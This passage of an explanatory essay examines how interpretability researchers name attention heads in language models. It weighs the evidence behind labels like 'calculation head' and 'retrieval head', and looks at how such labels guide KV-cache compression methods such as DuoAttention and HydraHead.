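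Both studies call the roles "intrinsic". Ma and colleagues list "intrinsic roles" among their conclusions, but their main experiments don't test the claim separately. Jiang and colleagues use the word because the maps of selected heads are similar in two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. This similarity suggests that training produces the arrangement fairly reliably, which is one reasonable meaning of "intrinsic". But it doesn't show that a head performs an intrinsic operation, because neither study gives a rule for computing a head's output from its inputs.

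The classifiers could also succeed for simpler reasons. Answers to calculation steps are likely to contain numbers, so a head that responds to digits could help identify these steps without doing any arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues checked that the questions for different functions had similar phrasing and length, but this doesn't rule out differences between the answers. They also gave each classifier the average output of the head's whole layer, so a head could score well partly because of the other heads in that layer.

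A head can also have more than one function, as 18% of the selected heads did in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed one function per head, and that a head's function may vary with context.

A more careful version of "calculation head" would be "one of 59 heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose outputs best identify calculation steps". It is harder to remember, but it doesn't imply that the head calculates.

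### Short names in research

A 60-word label is too long to put on each head in a circuit diagram. Short names also make results easier to compare. Merullo and colleagues, for example, could look in GPT-2 Medium for each named class of head from the IOI circuit.

Names also help researchers make predictions. For example, they correctly predicted that mover heads would reappear in the world capitals task. That task showed that the description "copies the attended name" was too narrow, and a vague description would have been harder to correct.

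A mostly accurate name is often enough for work on a circuit, where a head's behaviour in other text may not matter. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about features, which still lack a satisfactory definition: "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful".

The main argument against short names is that readers forget their scope. For example, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *HydraHead* that the IOI circuit established that individual heads are a fine enough unit to capture complex, multi-step computations. But the circuit covers one templated task in one small model, and it leaves out the neurons the model needs for that task.

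A shared name can also make different findings look comparable. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, a "retrieval head" is one whose output helps identify steps that involve looking something up. In research on compressing models, it is usually a head that matters when the model has to recall something from a long text. A head that fits one definition may not fit the other.

A good compromise is to give the full label once and then use a short name that includes the task. "IOI name mover" is only one word longer than "name mover", and readers can see from it where the evidence comes from. A name without a task, such as "copy suppression head", is better reserved for heads that researchers have also tested on ordinary text.

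### Labels in engineering

Forgetting a label's scope does more harm when engineers use the label to decide how to change a model. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text. To save memory, engineers can let some heads attend to the whole text and restrict the others to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Several methods keep full attention for the heads that matter for retrieval.

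Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, found that one of these methods, DuoAttention, worked fairly well on an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B but badly on a version trained to reason at length. The two versions did about equally well on a coding test without compression, but with it the reasoning version often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

Du and colleagues blame the choice of heads, which was based on recall tasks. But the reasoning version also produces much longer outputs, so small errors can build up more, and the choice of heads may not be the whole explanation. Their own method gives each head an adjustable mix of full and restricted attention, then uses reinforcement learning on maths problems to find the heads that need full attention. It reduced the cache by 20–60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

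HydraHead, a design from June 2026, replaces the attention mechanism in most heads. Tan and colleagues converted heads in Qwen3 1.7B to linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. To classify the heads, they patched each one on prompts where the model had to find an item hidden in a long text, rather than relying on names from earlier research. They classed 29 of the 448 heads as critical for retrieval and 407 as replaceable.

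Tan and colleagues left a quarter of the heads unconverted. The model scored 98.7% on simple retrieval within its normal text length when they chose those heads by measured importance, compared with 59.4% when they chose them at random.

"Replaceable" is still too strong a word for the other 407 heads. When Tan and colleagues converted all but a tenth of the heads, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 26.0% on hard reasoning tests and from 81.7% to 60.6% on simple retrieval in texts beyond the model's normal length. The unconverted tenth, about 45 heads, was large enough to include all 29 critical ones. Either the "replaceable" heads matter when enough of them change at once, or the conversion does damage that further training doesn't repair.

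Du and colleagues' term "reasoning-critical head" also sounds broad, but they define it by the change they plan to make. A head is reasoning-critical if restricting it to part of the text significantly worsens reasoning. "Head" here means a set of keys and values shared by four or seven ordinary heads in the models they tested. An engineer who wants to restrict heads this way can use the label directly, but it would be a poor guide to which heads to delete. Heads without the label still attend to recent text, and the model may depend on them for that.
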